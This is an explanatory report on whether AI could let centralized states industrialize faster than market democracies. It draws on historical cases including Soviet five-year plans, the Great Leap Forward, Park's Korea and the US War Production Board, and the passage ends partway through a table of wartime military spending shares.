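# Whether AI would let centralized states build up physical industry faster than market democracies

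## What would it mean for AI to help a state build industry faster?

Industrialization is the movement of a country's workers, savings and materials into factories, power stations, mines and their machinery. Governments have nearly always been involved. Most have worked through markets, by buying arms, taxing imports or lending cheaply to industries they favoured. A few went much further and used central planning, in which the state orders what each factory makes and from which inputs. The Soviet Union, the standard example, built heavy industry very quickly but later lost efficiency. The usual explanation is that its planners knew too little about what happened in the factories and could not make managers follow the plan.

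Some researchers now suspect that AI could remove much of that handicap and so affect the balance of power. The current form of the claim comes from a January 2026 podcast episode, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, in which Forethought researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discussed why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in building up physical industry. Such a regime could lose the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do the cognitive work that people do, at a competitive cost) and still win the race to industrial dominance. This would happen during what Forethought calls the industrial explosion, when physical output grows very fast because automated factories can build more automated factories. The question was still open in November 2026, when Forethought discussed in another episode whether a lead in space could make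 up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an earlier essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives two reasons for the advantage. Authoritarian countries may be able to reinvest more of what they produce, and they may be more willing to ignore environmental rules. Both reasons depend on what a government can impose on its people, not on how well it can run an economy from the centre, which is where AI is supposed to help. The claim therefore combines two separate abilities, and a country can have one without the other.

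### Who rules and who allocates

A centralized state is one where a central authority can direct investment, materials and labour across the economy, however its rulers came to office. In a decentralized economy, firms and households mostly settle those things by buying and selling. Centralization is separate from regime type, which concerns who rules. The V-Dem Institute, a research centre at the University of Gothenburg that rates countries on democracy, characterizes a regime in its codebook by who gets to select policies.

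People conflate democracy with market economies partly because of how the Cold War ended. Arthur Kroeber, who writes on the Chinese economy, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that most major countries had by then become democracies with market economies, and the rest were expected to converge on the same rules. China, which was authoritarian and very successful, didn't fit that expectation, and other countries had already cast doubt on it.

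| Case | Who ruled | Who allocated |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1930s | One-party dictatorship | Central planners |
| United States, 1943 | Elected government | Central boards for war materials, private firms under controls for much of the rest |
| South Korea, 1970s | Authoritarian president | Private firms, with credit steered by the state |
| China today | One-party state | Markets for most goods, with heavy state steering of credit and land |
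| United States today | Elected government with weakened checks | Mostly markets, with growing state intervention |

The Soviet Union of the 1930s is the usual example of a state with both political and economic control. The party ruled without competitive elections, and the central government set prices and targets for investment and output. In 1943 the United States government also had extensive control over industry, but it still faced competitive elections. Roosevelt's party had just lost seats in Congress and faced a presidential election the next year, though southern states still kept most Black citizens from voting. Meanwhile, the War Production Board was dividing the country's steel, copper and aluminium among military programmes and had halted production of civilian cars. Washington had acquired these powers in about two years and gave most of them up soon after the war.

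South Korea had roughly the reverse combination. Park Chung Hee abolished direct presidential elections in 1972 and then directed cheap credit from state-controlled banks to steel, ships and chemicals. But private conglomerates built the plants and had to sell much of the output abroad at world prices. This was industrial policy, in which the state steers a market economy toward chosen industries, and it leaves far more decisions to firms than a Soviet ministry did.

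China today allocates resources more like Park's Korea than Stalin's Russia, though its state has more ways to intervene than Park's did. The textbook *Comparative Economic Systems* (2021) classifies it as state capitalism, separate from the "planned socialism" of the Soviet Union and the "market capitalism" of the United States. There is little dispute about its political system, which *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies as a closed autocracy.

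V-Dem moved the United States from liberal to electoral democracy, the first time in over fifty years that it has lost the higher status. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* reports that the country's score on V-Dem's index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year, and notes that some academics dispute such ratings. The government has also become more involved in allocating capital. Rapley (2025) describes a second Trump administration full of businesspeople who meddle directly to reward the firms they expect to win. Private investors still decide where most American capital goes, so the United States remains well short of a centralized state, but it is a less clear example of a market democracy than it was ten years ago.

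If AI makes planning easier, it would help any state that plans, whether it is a democracy or an autocracy. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AGI could support a new form of democratic socialism by relaxing the limits on computation. An autocracy may leave allocation largely to markets, as Chile's military government did, and gain little from better planning tools. Autocracies may still have a distinct advantage in being able to hold down consumption without facing voters, but that power doesn't depend on AI.

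Each axis also groups unlike cases. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (2025) reports that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, with both very good and very bad outcomes, and calls this one of the best-established findings in its field. Some of the spread seems to come from how rulers hold power. The University of Chicago Harris School's *Personalist penalty* summarizes research by Christopher Blattman, Scott Gehlbach and Zeyang Yu, who found that autocracies under a single dominant leader tend to do significantly worse than both democracies and autocracies with stronger institutions. Among rich democracies, Kenworthy reports in *The Good Society* that public employment ranges from under 10 percent of workers in Japan and Germany to around 30 percent in Norway, Sweden and Denmark. Most of those Nordic public employees are teachers, nurses and similar workers,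 so a large public workforce doesn't show that a state is centralized enough to tell a steel mill what to produce.

### What a planner has to do

Planning costs are the costs of gathering information, working out a consistent plan, sending out orders and checking that people carry them out.

Gathering information means finding out, for example, that the largest press jams when the sheet steel arrives slightly thin and so produces only four fifths of its official capacity, which the press operator knows but the ministry does not. Calculating a plan means working out that 10,000 tractors need 40,000 wheels, that the wheels need steel and rubber, that the steel needs coal, and that the coal mine needs trucks with wheels of their own, then adjusting all the quantities until they are consistent. Sending orders means telling the night shift about Monday's new axle before anyone drills the holes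 for the old one. Checking compliance means going to the yard to see whether the 10,000 tractors in the manager's report all have gearboxes.

More computing power helps directly with the wheels and the coal, but it does nothing about a manager who hides the missing gearboxes. Friedrich Hayek thought gathering local knowledge was the hard part. In an essay for the IMF (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey adds that checking was also a weakness, because when technology was changing, Soviet planners had no benchmarks for judging a factory's performance and so could not tell who was slacking.

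In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, discussed how AI might change this. Besiroglu said that a human worker both sees and interprets, whereas machines can split the two, with sensors on the factory floor and a central model, far larger than the ones that carry out the actions, doing the interpreting. Patel gave the example of Tesla, which collects driving data from its cars and sends them improvements from headquarters. That covers gathering information, calculating and sending orders. On compliance, Erdil said that markets exist partly to give people the right incentives, which may matter less when the workers are AIs.

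Neither guest took this as settling the matter. Erdil guessed that central planning would probably still not be optimal, and Besiroglu noted that a much bigger economy would also be harder to plan. Patel's example was that Apple, with its present computers, might plan the economy of ancient Uruk well but could not plan today's world economy. The feasibility of planning therefore depends on planning capacity relative to the economy's complexity, and AI would increase both. Erdil's remark about incentives applies only to workers whose preferences their owner can train. A state that still relies on human factory managers, or on officials to file reports, would still have the old incentive problem.

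### Speed and efficiency

A country can build industry fast and use it badly. Economists separate the two with growth accounting, which in its simplest form starts from the equation Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a). Y is output, K the stock of capital (machines, buildings, power lines), L labour, and a the share of income that goes to capital. A is total factor productivity, or TFP, which means output per unit of capital and labour combined and is the usual measure of efficiency. Taking logarithms and then the rate of change over time gives

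g_Y = g_A + a·g_K + (1 − a)·g_L

where each g is a growth rate. Statisticians can measure output, capital and labour after a fashion. They cannot observe A, so they calculate g_A as whatever growth is left over, and it absorbs their errors as well as real gains in efficiency.

Suppose a is 0.4 in a country whose government holds down consumption and invests the savings in plant, so capital grows 12 percent a year. It also moves peasants into the new factories, so labour grows 3 percent. Productivity does not improve, so g_A is zero. Output then grows by 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 3 = 6.6 percent a year and doubles in about eleven years. A neighbour with the same a, 2 percent TFP growth, 4 percent capital growth and 1 percent labour growth is better run, but for now its output grows only 4.2 percent a year.

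Capital growth of 12 percent a year is hard to sustain because it is nearly twice as fast as output growth, so the country must invest a larger share of output each year to keep up the pace. If it starts with capital worth one and a half years of output and 5 percent of its machines wear out annually, it must invest about 26 percent of output in the first year, about 42 percent after ten years and nearly 70 percent after twenty. Long before then, people will want more consumer goods. Economists call growth from adding inputs extensive growth, and it can be extremely fast for a decade or two. The required investment share rises because labour grows more slowly than capital, so machines that could replace workers might ease the problem.

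### What counts as faster

"Faster" has at least three sensible meanings: the years a country needs to reach a given capacity, the share of its output that it invests, and the growth rate of its output. In a hypothetical example, three economies each devote a quarter of their investment to a strategic industry such as robots, and keep doing so as investment rises in line with output. The units are arbitrary.

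| | Large economy | High-investment economy | Fast-growing economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at the start | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Share of output invested | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Output growth per year | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Years to build plant costing 20 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 14 |
| Years to build plant costing 200 | 27 | 24 | 37 |

Each economy leads on a different measure. The large economy reaches the modest target first, even though it invests the smallest share and grows the slowest, because a fifth of 100 is more than two fifths of 40. If the target is ten times larger, the high-investment economy reaches it first, because its faster growth has more time to compound. The fast-growing economy has the highest growth rate but reaches neither target first. A claim that a country would win the industrial race therefore needs to specify the size of the target and a date.

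The investment share is the weakest of the three measures of success because it counts everything a country invests, including what is wasted. Capacity has a similar flaw because it includes idle factories. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, argue that weak demand, overcapacity and persistent deflation rule China out as the leader of such a revolution. A country in that position can build many factories and get little output from them. The idle plant is mostly waste in a consumer economy, but it might be useful as a military reserve.

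Forecasts of the industrial explosion measure output growth, usually as a doubling time (how long output takes to double). Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* examines Damon Binder's estimate that an economy building copies of itself with free labour would double roughly every year. At that pace, an economy half the size of its rival needs a year's head start to draw level, and the large economy's advantage in the table would not last long.

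## How fast have centralized states industrialized?

No planned economy has doubled its output in a year, the rate that Forethought's researchers discuss. The Soviet Union industrialized faster than almost any other poor country of its time, but the estimates most Western historians use put its output growth in the 1930s at only about 5 percent a year, enough to double output in roughly fourteen years. Official Soviet figures implied a doubling in a little over five years. Economists still disagree about how much of the growth planning caused.

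### The Soviet Union, 1928 to 1940

Stalin's government started from a low base. *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2024) reports that revolution and civil war had cut GDP per head to 63 percent below its 1913 level by 1921. Recovery was quick under the New Economic Policy (NEP), which let peasants sell grain on the market again, but in 1928 the average person was still slightly poorer than in 1913.

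The first Soviet five-year plan began in 1928 and raised investment. Abram Bergson, an American economist who reconstructed the Soviet national accounts from outside the country, estimated that gross investment rose from about an eighth of output in 1928 to about a quarter in 1937. Much of it went into making more capital. Robert Allen's *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, which summarizes his book *Farm to Factory* (2003), reports that the share of producer goods (steel, cement, machine tools) that went back into the producer-goods industries rose from 7 percent in the 1920s to 23 percent in the mid-1930s. The Soviet economist Grigorii Feldman had expressed the reasoning in equations in 1928. Steel used to build a blast furnace helps make more steel every year afterwards, while steel made into saucepans does not.

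The new plants drew their workers mainly from the villages. *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) puts agriculture's share of the labour force at 74 percent in 1928 and 54 percent in 1940. The potential gain from moving workers out of farming was large because farm work produced so little. In figures used by Zhuravskaya and colleagues, farming employed 87 percent of workers in 1928 but produced 48 percent of GDP, so the average worker outside farming produced about seven times as much as the average farmer. If both averages held steady while a fifth of the labour force changed sectors, GDP would rise by 69 percent. This estimate depends heavily on who counts as a farmer, and with the lower starting share of 74 percent, the same move adds only about 27 percent.

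The state needed grain to feed the towns and to pay for foreign machines, but peasants had little reason to sell it at the low official price. From late 1929 the government forced them into collective farms, which had to deliver quotas at prices the state set. The state then sold the food in the towns for much more. According to Allen, this margin, called the turnover tax, financed the investment boom. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, and the country lost about half its livestock. The state kept exporting grain, about 5 million tonnes in each of 1930 and 1931 and well over a million in 1932, when people were already starving.

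Historians estimate that the Soviet famine of 1932–33 killed between 5 million and 10.8 million people. Ukraine, where the famine is called the Holodomor, lost the most people, and Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its population. Allen, who thinks well of Soviet economic performance, blames the famine on how the state distributed food, not on an absolute shortage. The state also deported about 2.5 million people it labelled kulaks, or better-off peasants, though that count includes some deported from newly annexed regions in the 1940s. Zhuravskaya and colleagues put political executions under Stalin at about a million, more than three quarters of them in 1937 and 1938, and recorded deaths in the labour camps at nearly 1.6 million.

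Foreign firms supplied many of the designs for Soviet industry. The Cleveland firm Arthur McKee planned the steelworks at Magnitogorsk on the model of US Steel's plant at Gary, Indiana. Albert Kahn, the architect of Ford's factories in Detroit, designed the Stalingrad tractor plant, whose steel frame was shipped across the Atlantic in pieces. Ford helped equip a car factory at Nizhny Novgorod that built a version of the Model A. Allen argues that the Soviet Union did not have to import machinery to grow quickly, since its own heavy industry could supply the equipment. That may be right about the machines themselves, but Soviet-built equipment could still depend on foreign designs, as with a lathe built in Moscow to a German design.

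Between 1928 and 1940, according to Cheremukhin and colleagues, Soviet production of pig iron rose 4.5 times, electricity 9 times and machine tools 20 times. Combining these products into a single growth rate is much harder, and estimates differ by a factor of more than four. The lowest in the table comes from Grigorii Khanin, a Soviet economist who distrusted the official statistics and recalculated them.

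| Estimate | Period | Output growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Official Soviet figures | 1928–40 | about 14% |
| Bergson, at 1928 prices | 1928–37 | about 12% |
| Bergson, at 1937 prices | 1928–37 | about 5.5% |
| Allen, at 1937 prices | 1928–39 | 5.0% |
| Khanin | 1928–40 | about 3% |

Bergson's two rows describe the same factories and farms at different prices. Suppose a country grows 4,000 tonnes of grain every year while its output of machines rises from 10 to 100. If a machine costs as much as 100 tonnes of grain, as it might when the country makes very few, total output valued in grain nearly triples, from 5,000 to 14,000 tonnes. If a machine costs 20 tonnes, as it might once factories make them in large numbers, total output rises 43 percent, from 4,200 to 6,000 tonnes. Soviet statisticians got something like the first result because they used the prices of 1926–27, when machinery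 was scarce and expensive. Neither set of prices is wrong, but the later prices better reflect what the goods were worth once the country had them.

Economists also disagree about whether the boom reduced ordinary people's consumption. Bergson and Janet Chapman found that consumption per person fell and did not regain its 1928 level until around 1950. Allen finds that it rose by about a quarter between 1928 and the late 1930s, even though wages fell in most urban jobs. He attributes the rise to millions of people moving from very poor villages to somewhat less poor towns. Later historians have criticized his estimate of how much food was left for people to eat.

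### How much of the growth came from planning?

Allen credits planning with most of Soviet industrial growth. He built a fifty-equation model of the Soviet economy and used it to simulate 1928 to 1939 under different policies. The table starts with the policies least like Stalin's and adds one change at a time.

| Policies | Simulated GDP in 1939 (1937 prices) |
|---|---|
| Market farming, firms that hire only when it pays, investment pattern of the 1920s | 240.6 |
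| Investment shifted towards heavy industry | 290.3 |
| Firms given output targets and soft budgets | 348.3 |
| Agriculture collectivized | 364.6 |

GDP in 1928 was 200.9, so the first row means no growth per head in eleven years. The shift towards heavy industry adds 21 percent and soft budgets add another 20 percent. A firm has what the economist János Kornai called a soft budget constraint when it expects the state to cover its losses and so does not economize. In Allen's model this helps, though it is normally a defect. A factory with a target to meet will hire a peasant whose work is worth less than the wage, and who would otherwise have produced next to nothing on an overcrowded farm. Collectivization adds only 5 percent, mostly by driving people off the land sooner. Actual GDP in 1939 was 344.9, within 1 percent of the simulation without collectivization.

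Cheremukhin, Golosov, Guriev and Tsyvinski compared Stalin's economy with a continuation of the tsarist one. In a market without obstacles, people would leave the farms until work paid about the same in both places. In Russia between 1885 and 1913, urban wages were about twice as high as rural ones. The team treated this kind of gap, which economists call a wedge, as a measure of whatever kept people on the land. They estimated the wedges for the tsarist economy, then projected that economy to 1940. The Soviet economy had no real market wages or interest rates, so they calculated the wedges that would have led a market economy to the same quantities of labour, capital and output.

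The published version, *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (2017), blames tsarist Russia's slow industrialization mainly on monopolies and barriers to new firms. A cartel restricts output to keep prices up, but a planner who orders as much steel as possible has no such motive. The paper attributes most of the Soviet transformation to the removal of this obstacle. But productivity fell 10 percent below the tsarist trend in farming and 7 percent below it in manufacturing, which cancelled most of the gain. Guriev said in an interview for Broadstreet's *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?* that Stalin's economy had only slightly outperformed the tsarist trend. Without the monopolies, a tsarist economy would have had a GDP per head about 50 percent higher than the Soviet one by 1940.

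Guriev objects that Allen's model assumes things it should derive, such as how capital is split between sectors and how fast people leave the villages. Allen's best reply is that late tsarist growth might not have lasted. He calculates that more than half of it came from farm output and from transporting and trading grain, while world wheat prices were rising. Prices collapsed between the wars, and other wheat exporters, such as Argentina and Australia, stagnated or declined. If Russia had done the same, the growth projected for it after 1913 would be too high, and Stalin's economy would look better by comparison.

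One independent test gives Allen some support. Korolev (2021), whose work Zhuravskaya and colleagues survey, projected Russia's economy without the revolution, using countries whose economies had moved with Russia's before 1917. The projected economy grew steadily through the 1920s, but in most versions Russia ended the 1930s poorer than the real Soviet Union, though the result depends on the details of the method. The survey concludes that Stalin's economy did not beat reasonable projections of the tsarist trend, but Guriev co-wrote both the survey and the paper that reached that result, so the survey does not independently confirm it.

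In both sides' models, collectivization was the most violent part of Stalin's programme and did the least for growth. Both find that continuing the NEP, under which peasants still sold to the towns, would probably have done better. In the model by Guriev's team, how much better depends on productivity growth. At the tsarist rate of 0.5 percent a year, Stalin's economy starts behind a continued NEP and catches up by the end of the 1930s. At 2 percent, which Japan achieved in those years, the NEP economy comes out well ahead.

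### The Great Leap Forward

China tried to industrialize even faster, and the attempt ended in disaster. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government decided to double steel production within the year. It merged peasant households into communes of several thousand families and set tens of millions of people to work on dams, canals and small "backyard furnaces", many of which melted down household pots and pans. Investment reached more than 40 percent of national income in 1959, a larger share than in the Soviet Union under Stalin.

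China's Great Leap Forward officially met its steel target, but about 3 million of the 11 million tonnes were unusable. Officials competed to report record harvests and claimed 375 million tonnes of grain for 1958, when the real figure was about 200 million. The state based its grain purchases on the false figure. By 1960 the harvest had fallen to under 150 million tonnes, partly because so many farmers had been away making steel. China kept exporting grain during the famine. Most estimates of the death toll lie between 15 million and 45 million. Steel output in 1962 was little more than a third of its 1960 peak.

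China's Great Leap Forward had the labour and investment that the Soviet industrialization drive had, so a shortage of either cannot explain its failure. Its backyard furnaces were the wrong technology, and nobody with authority learned the true size of the harvest in time. China's previous five-year plan had gone much better, with around 150 large projects that Soviet engineers helped design and equip.

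Over a longer period, the Soviet Union and China look more alike. Cheremukhin and his co-authors compared Soviet policy from 1928 with Chinese policy from 1957. As Zhuravskaya and colleagues report, China moved workers off the land more slowly and did more damage to farm productivity, but its manufacturing productivity grew faster. The effect on GDP per head was about the same.

### South Korea's heavy-industry drive

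Park Chung Hee announced South Korea's industrial drive in January 1973 and left private firms to build the plants. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) traces his motive, which was military, to Richard Nixon's declaration in 1969 that the United States would stop giving its Asian allies direct military support. North Korea had built up its arms industry during the 1960s, while the South had none. Park's government chose six sectors to supply a future arms industry: steel, nonferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Foreign lenders had been sceptical, and in 1969 the World Bank had helped to block a steel mill on the grounds that Korea had no comparative advantage in steel.

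The main tool was credit. Subsidized "policy loans" made up half of all domestic credit, and their interest rates averaged 5 percentage points below those on ordinary loans. Before 1973 the government had favoured exporters in any industry, and the drive switched that support to the chosen sectors. The state's direct lending to those sectors declined after 1979.

The drive's effects can be measured because it had a clear start and end. Lane assembled data on Korean manufacturing industries from 1967 to 1986 and compared the targeted industries with the others, year by year, before and after 1973. If both groups had been growing at similar rates until then, a gap that opened afterwards was probably the effect of the policy. Relative to the others, the targeted industries' output grew by more than 100 percent and their labour productivity by more than 15 percent. They were also 10 percentage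 points more likely to become competitive exporters. Industries that bought the steel and chemicals expanded too. Many of these gains appeared slowly and lasted after 1979, so an evaluation at the end of the drive would have missed part of them.

Comparing favoured industries with the rest measures the gap between them, which can widen because the favoured ones took capital from the others. Lane found that investment in the other industries did not fall. He also compared Korean industries with the same industries abroad, in case heavy industry was booming everywhere. The design cannot show how much faster the whole economy grew, or whether a government that picked different sectors would have done as well. Korea's planners took much of their sector list from Japan, which was a good guide.

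### Do autocracies industrialize more?

Stalin, Mao and Park were all autocrats, and the results ranged from export industries to mass starvation. The broadest test of whether regime type matters on average is *Regimes and Industrialization*, which uses data on most countries over about 200 years. In this V-Dem working paper, Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen (2020) expected autocracies to industrialize more, for three reasons. An autocrat depends on a small group of supporters, and a cheap loan or a tariff is an efficient way to reward a few industrialists while everyone else pays. Autocrats also have more to fear from war and revolt, because they are more likely to lose power after a lost war, so they value steel and railways. And they can use harsher methods, such as taking land for a factory without years of lawsuits or jailing the people who object.

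To test this, the study gives each country a stock of democracy that builds up over time and fades by 1 percent annually. It then compares each country with itself over time, allowing for income, population and worldwide trends. The effect sizes are for two imaginary countries with no democratic past. One is about as democratic as 1950s Britain for ten years, while the other remains a dictatorship. Five years after that, the dictatorship carries about 49 percent more rail freight, and manufacturing makes up about 3 percent more of its GDP. It also produces 24 percent more iron and steel, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. The result for energy use is stronger than the one for freight.

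These measures are relevant to this report because they mostly cover heavy industry and its inputs. But a dictatorship could have a larger manufacturing share partly because its services are small, and the measures leave out the higher wages and public spending of democracies in the same data. Gerring and colleagues warn that more industry need not mean faster growth in GDP per head, and they cite Mao's Great Leap as an example of state-led industrialization that probably hurt growth in the long run.

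The best-known evidence on overall growth favours democracy. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson, 2019) covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic during a recession, so the recovery can be mistaken for an effect of democracy. To avoid this, the paper controls for each country's GDP in the years before the change. It also estimates the effect using waves of democratization in neighbouring countries, which are less likely to reflect a country's own economy. Under either method, GDP per head was about 20 percent higher after 25 years than it would otherwise have been, or about 0.7 percent a year of extra growth.

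Both findings can be true, because a democracy may gain more from schools, health and productivity while an autocracy gains more from factories and machinery. In a contest over factories and weapons, the autocracy's advantage matters more in the short run, but the democracy's grows in importance the longer the contest lasts.

Comparisons based on official GDP probably overstate autocracies' growth. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022) compares reported growth with satellite measurements of night-time light, which governments can hardly fake. The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. The same increase in light went with higher reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. This implies that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, reporting 2.7 percent, for example, when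 the true rate is 2 percent. The difference is larger where a government has more reason to exaggerate or faces fewer checks.

Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that the exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which no outsider can verify, while trade figures, which foreign partners also record, stay fairly accurate. An industrializing state would especially want its investment figures to look good. The size of the bias is less certain than its direction. Night-time light may track output differently in a country that builds steel mills than in one that builds shopping streets, and estimates of exaggeration are smaller when researchers let the link between light and output vary by country.

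Gerring and colleagues use physical measures, such as freight and steel, which avoid the pricing problems that distort GDP, but most of these figures still came from government reports. Governments can report steel that was never made or was unusable, as in China in 1958.

### How much was catch-up?

The Soviet and Korean drives both used technology that already existed elsewhere. Soviet planners modelled Magnitogorsk on a steelworks in Indiana, and Park's officials borrowed parts of their programme from a Japanese economic plan of 1958–68. Copying makes planning much easier because others have already worked out what to build by trial and error. Engineers with the drawings of a working steel mill know that it will make steel and roughly how much ore, coke and power it needs. The Great Leap departed from proven designs, and its furnaces produced slag instead of steel.

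Poor countries do not always catch up. The tsarist empire could borrow most of the foreign technology later available to the Soviet Union, yet its GDP per head fell from 35 percent of the American level in 1860 to 22 percent in 1913, according to Zhuravskaya and colleagues. Allen counts only a handful of countries that were poor in the early twentieth century and then prospered, among them Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Soviet Union. A state that forces up investment and moves people into factories can achieve growth that most poor countries did not. From 1928 to 1970, Soviet GDP per head grew faster than the average for the richer OECD countries, despite a devastating war.

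Japan, a market economy, did better than the Soviet Union. Before the First World War, the income per head of Japan and Russia had been close, and they faced similarly large obstacles to growth. Between the wars, Japan reduced those obstacles and raised its manufacturing productivity, while Soviet manufacturing productivity fell below even the tsarist trend. Guriev's team estimates that Russia would have grown far more with Japan's policies than it did under Stalin. The Soviet pace depended on large stocks of underused farm labour and foreign designs, and growth slowed once the country had used up most of the spare labour.

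## Can market democracies mobilize as fast in an emergency?

The United States also had idle labour when it began to rearm in 1940. About one worker in seven was unemployed by the usual count, and many factories had run below capacity for most of a decade. Over the next four years it carried out an industrial mobilization, quickly moving a large share of its economy's resources into building or running physical industry. Munitions output started from almost nothing and grew elevenfold between 1940 and 1942, doubling about every seven months. Total output grew about 12 percent a year from 1940 to 1944, more than twice the usual Western estimate for Soviet growth in the 1930s.

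The table's figures for military spending and weapons come from Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*. His weapon counts begin in December 1941, when the United States entered the war, so the table shows only full years.

| United States | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military spending, share of national income | 2% | 11% | 31% | 42% | 42% |
| Munitions, billions of dollars at 1943 costs | 2.8 | 8.5 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 |
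| Combat aircraft | – | – | 24,900 | 54,100 | 74,100 |
| Major naval vessels | – | – | 1,854 | 2,654 | 2,247 |

From 1942 to 1944 American factories made more combat aircraft than Germany, Italy and Japan combined. Civilians gave up little for this. On Harrison's figures, total American output rose 59 percent between 1940 and 1944, while nonmilitary output fell by only about a tenth. The estimates are rough because the government was the only buyer of weapons such as bombers, so no competitive market set their prices. The economist Simon Kuznets, who allowed for inefficiency in the new arms plants, put war output in 1943 about 40 percent below the official figure.

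### Why the priority ratings failed

Washington first tried to steer materials by ranking military contracts. Government offices rated each contract from A-1 down through A-10 to B and C, and manufacturers had to finish higher-rated work first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how the ratings lost their meaning, a process people called priorities inflation. An official who rated every contract A-1 escaped blame if a tank arrived late. Prime contractors could rate their own suppliers' orders, and they marked those A-1 too. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, and it later added AAA above them all.

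A rating sets only the order in which a supplier fills orders. Suppose a mill can roll 100 tonnes of plate a month and has A-1 orders for 150. The ratings don't determine which 50 tonnes to leave out, and an official can issue another A-1 rating without giving anything up. A shipyard may get its plate while the factory that makes the ship's valves gets none, so the hull sits unfinished. *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the wartime government, reports that scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped for short periods in the summer and autumn of 1942 when materials ran out.

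The War Production Board, which Roosevelt had set up in January 1942 to run the war economy, then tried a system much closer to Soviet planning. Under its Production Requirements Plan, each manufacturer reported its contracts and stocks, and the Board decided how much the firm could buy of each material on a long list. The Board had too few staff to handle the reports, and Time magazine blamed the plan's failure on its own red tape.

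### Planning with three metals

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the Board, designed the replacement, and the government announced it in November 1942. The Controlled Materials Plan rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. Agencies such as the War Department, the Navy and the Maritime Commission told the Board how much of each metal their programmes needed. There were seven of these agencies at first and fourteen by August 1943 (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943). The Board compared their requests with what the mills could supply and gave each agency a fixed tonnage for the quarter. The agency trimmed its programmes to fit and divided the metal among its main contractors as numbered allotments. A tank maker passed part of its allotment to its transmission supplier, which passed part of that to a gear maker. The gear maker sent the allotment number to a steel mill with its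 order, and the mill filled the order and reported the shipment to the Board. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* barred agencies from exceeding their allotments, a limit the earlier priority ratings had lacked. An admiral who wanted more destroyers now had to take the steel from the Navy's share.

The Board could control so much production through three metals because almost every weapon contains at least one of them, in amounts that engineers know in advance. A general who asks for steel for 1,000 tanks and gets enough for 850 no longer needs 1,000 engines, or the machine tools and welders to build 1,000 tanks. By cutting his steel, the Board also cut his demand for thousands of other items it never had to count. In the last quarter of 1943 the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, and the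 Board allotted them about 85 percent of that. It had to settle a few dozen main figures each quarter, and the contractors, who knew how much steel a gearbox took, worked out the rest.

The method works less well when the scarcest input isn't metal. By 1944 the shipyards lacked propulsion machinery and skilled workers more than steel. The rubber shortage was worse, because the country had almost no domestic source. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* dates the loss of nearly all natural supplies to April 1942, after Japan's conquests. The government put a separate official in charge of rubber.

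The agencies also padded their requests. The office that allocated aluminium to aircraft plants overstated its needs for about two quarters and did not cut its production plans when the Board gave it less. So even a plan that used very little information gave people a reason to misreport that information, and they began doing so within months.

### Did the plan win the production war?

Most historians have credited the Controlled Materials Plan with the American success. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think it came too late to explain it. The plan became compulsory in July 1943, when monthly munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak. They looked for the months when output growth for each kind of munition sped up or slowed down, and found an acceleration just after Pearl Harbor and a slowdown around the end of 1943. Only ammunition sped up in between, in February 1943, before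 the plan's trial run began. Contractors often didn't use all their allotments, which suggests that metal was no longer very scarce.

They compare the mobilization to a gold rush. The government offered high prices and paid for much of the new plant, and firms rushed in. After-tax corporate profits rose about 40 percent between 1939 and 1942. Alcoa, which had been slow to expand in the late 1930s, tripled its aluminium output between 1941 and 1943 once the government took on most of the risk. Henry Kaiser, who had built dams, went into shipbuilding.

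The timing evidence is convincing about the total quantity of weapons, but weaker on whether the plan produced a better mix of them, which was one of its purposes. It also does not show that a market would have managed alone. The government bought the weapons, had stopped the production of civilian cars in early 1942, and paid for roughly two thirds of the new factories and equipment for war production. By 1943 it directed enough of the economy to count as a centralized state, though it mostly told firms what to make and let them work out how.

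### Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union

The table uses Harrison's figures to compare the American effort with that of other countries. The Soviet shares are at constant prices and the others at current prices. The last column gives each country's largest rise over any two years, in percentage points. The largest American rise was 31 points, from 1941 to 1943.

| Military share of national income | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Fastest two-year rise |
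|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 15% | 44% | 53% | 52% | 55% | 53% | 38 |
| Germany | 23% | 40% | 52% | 64% | 70% | – | 29 |
| Soviet Union | – | 17% | 28% | 61% | 61% | 53% | 44 |
| Italy | 8% | 12% | 23% | 22% | 21% | – | 15 |
| Japan | 22% | 22% | 27% | 33% | 43% | 76% | 43 |

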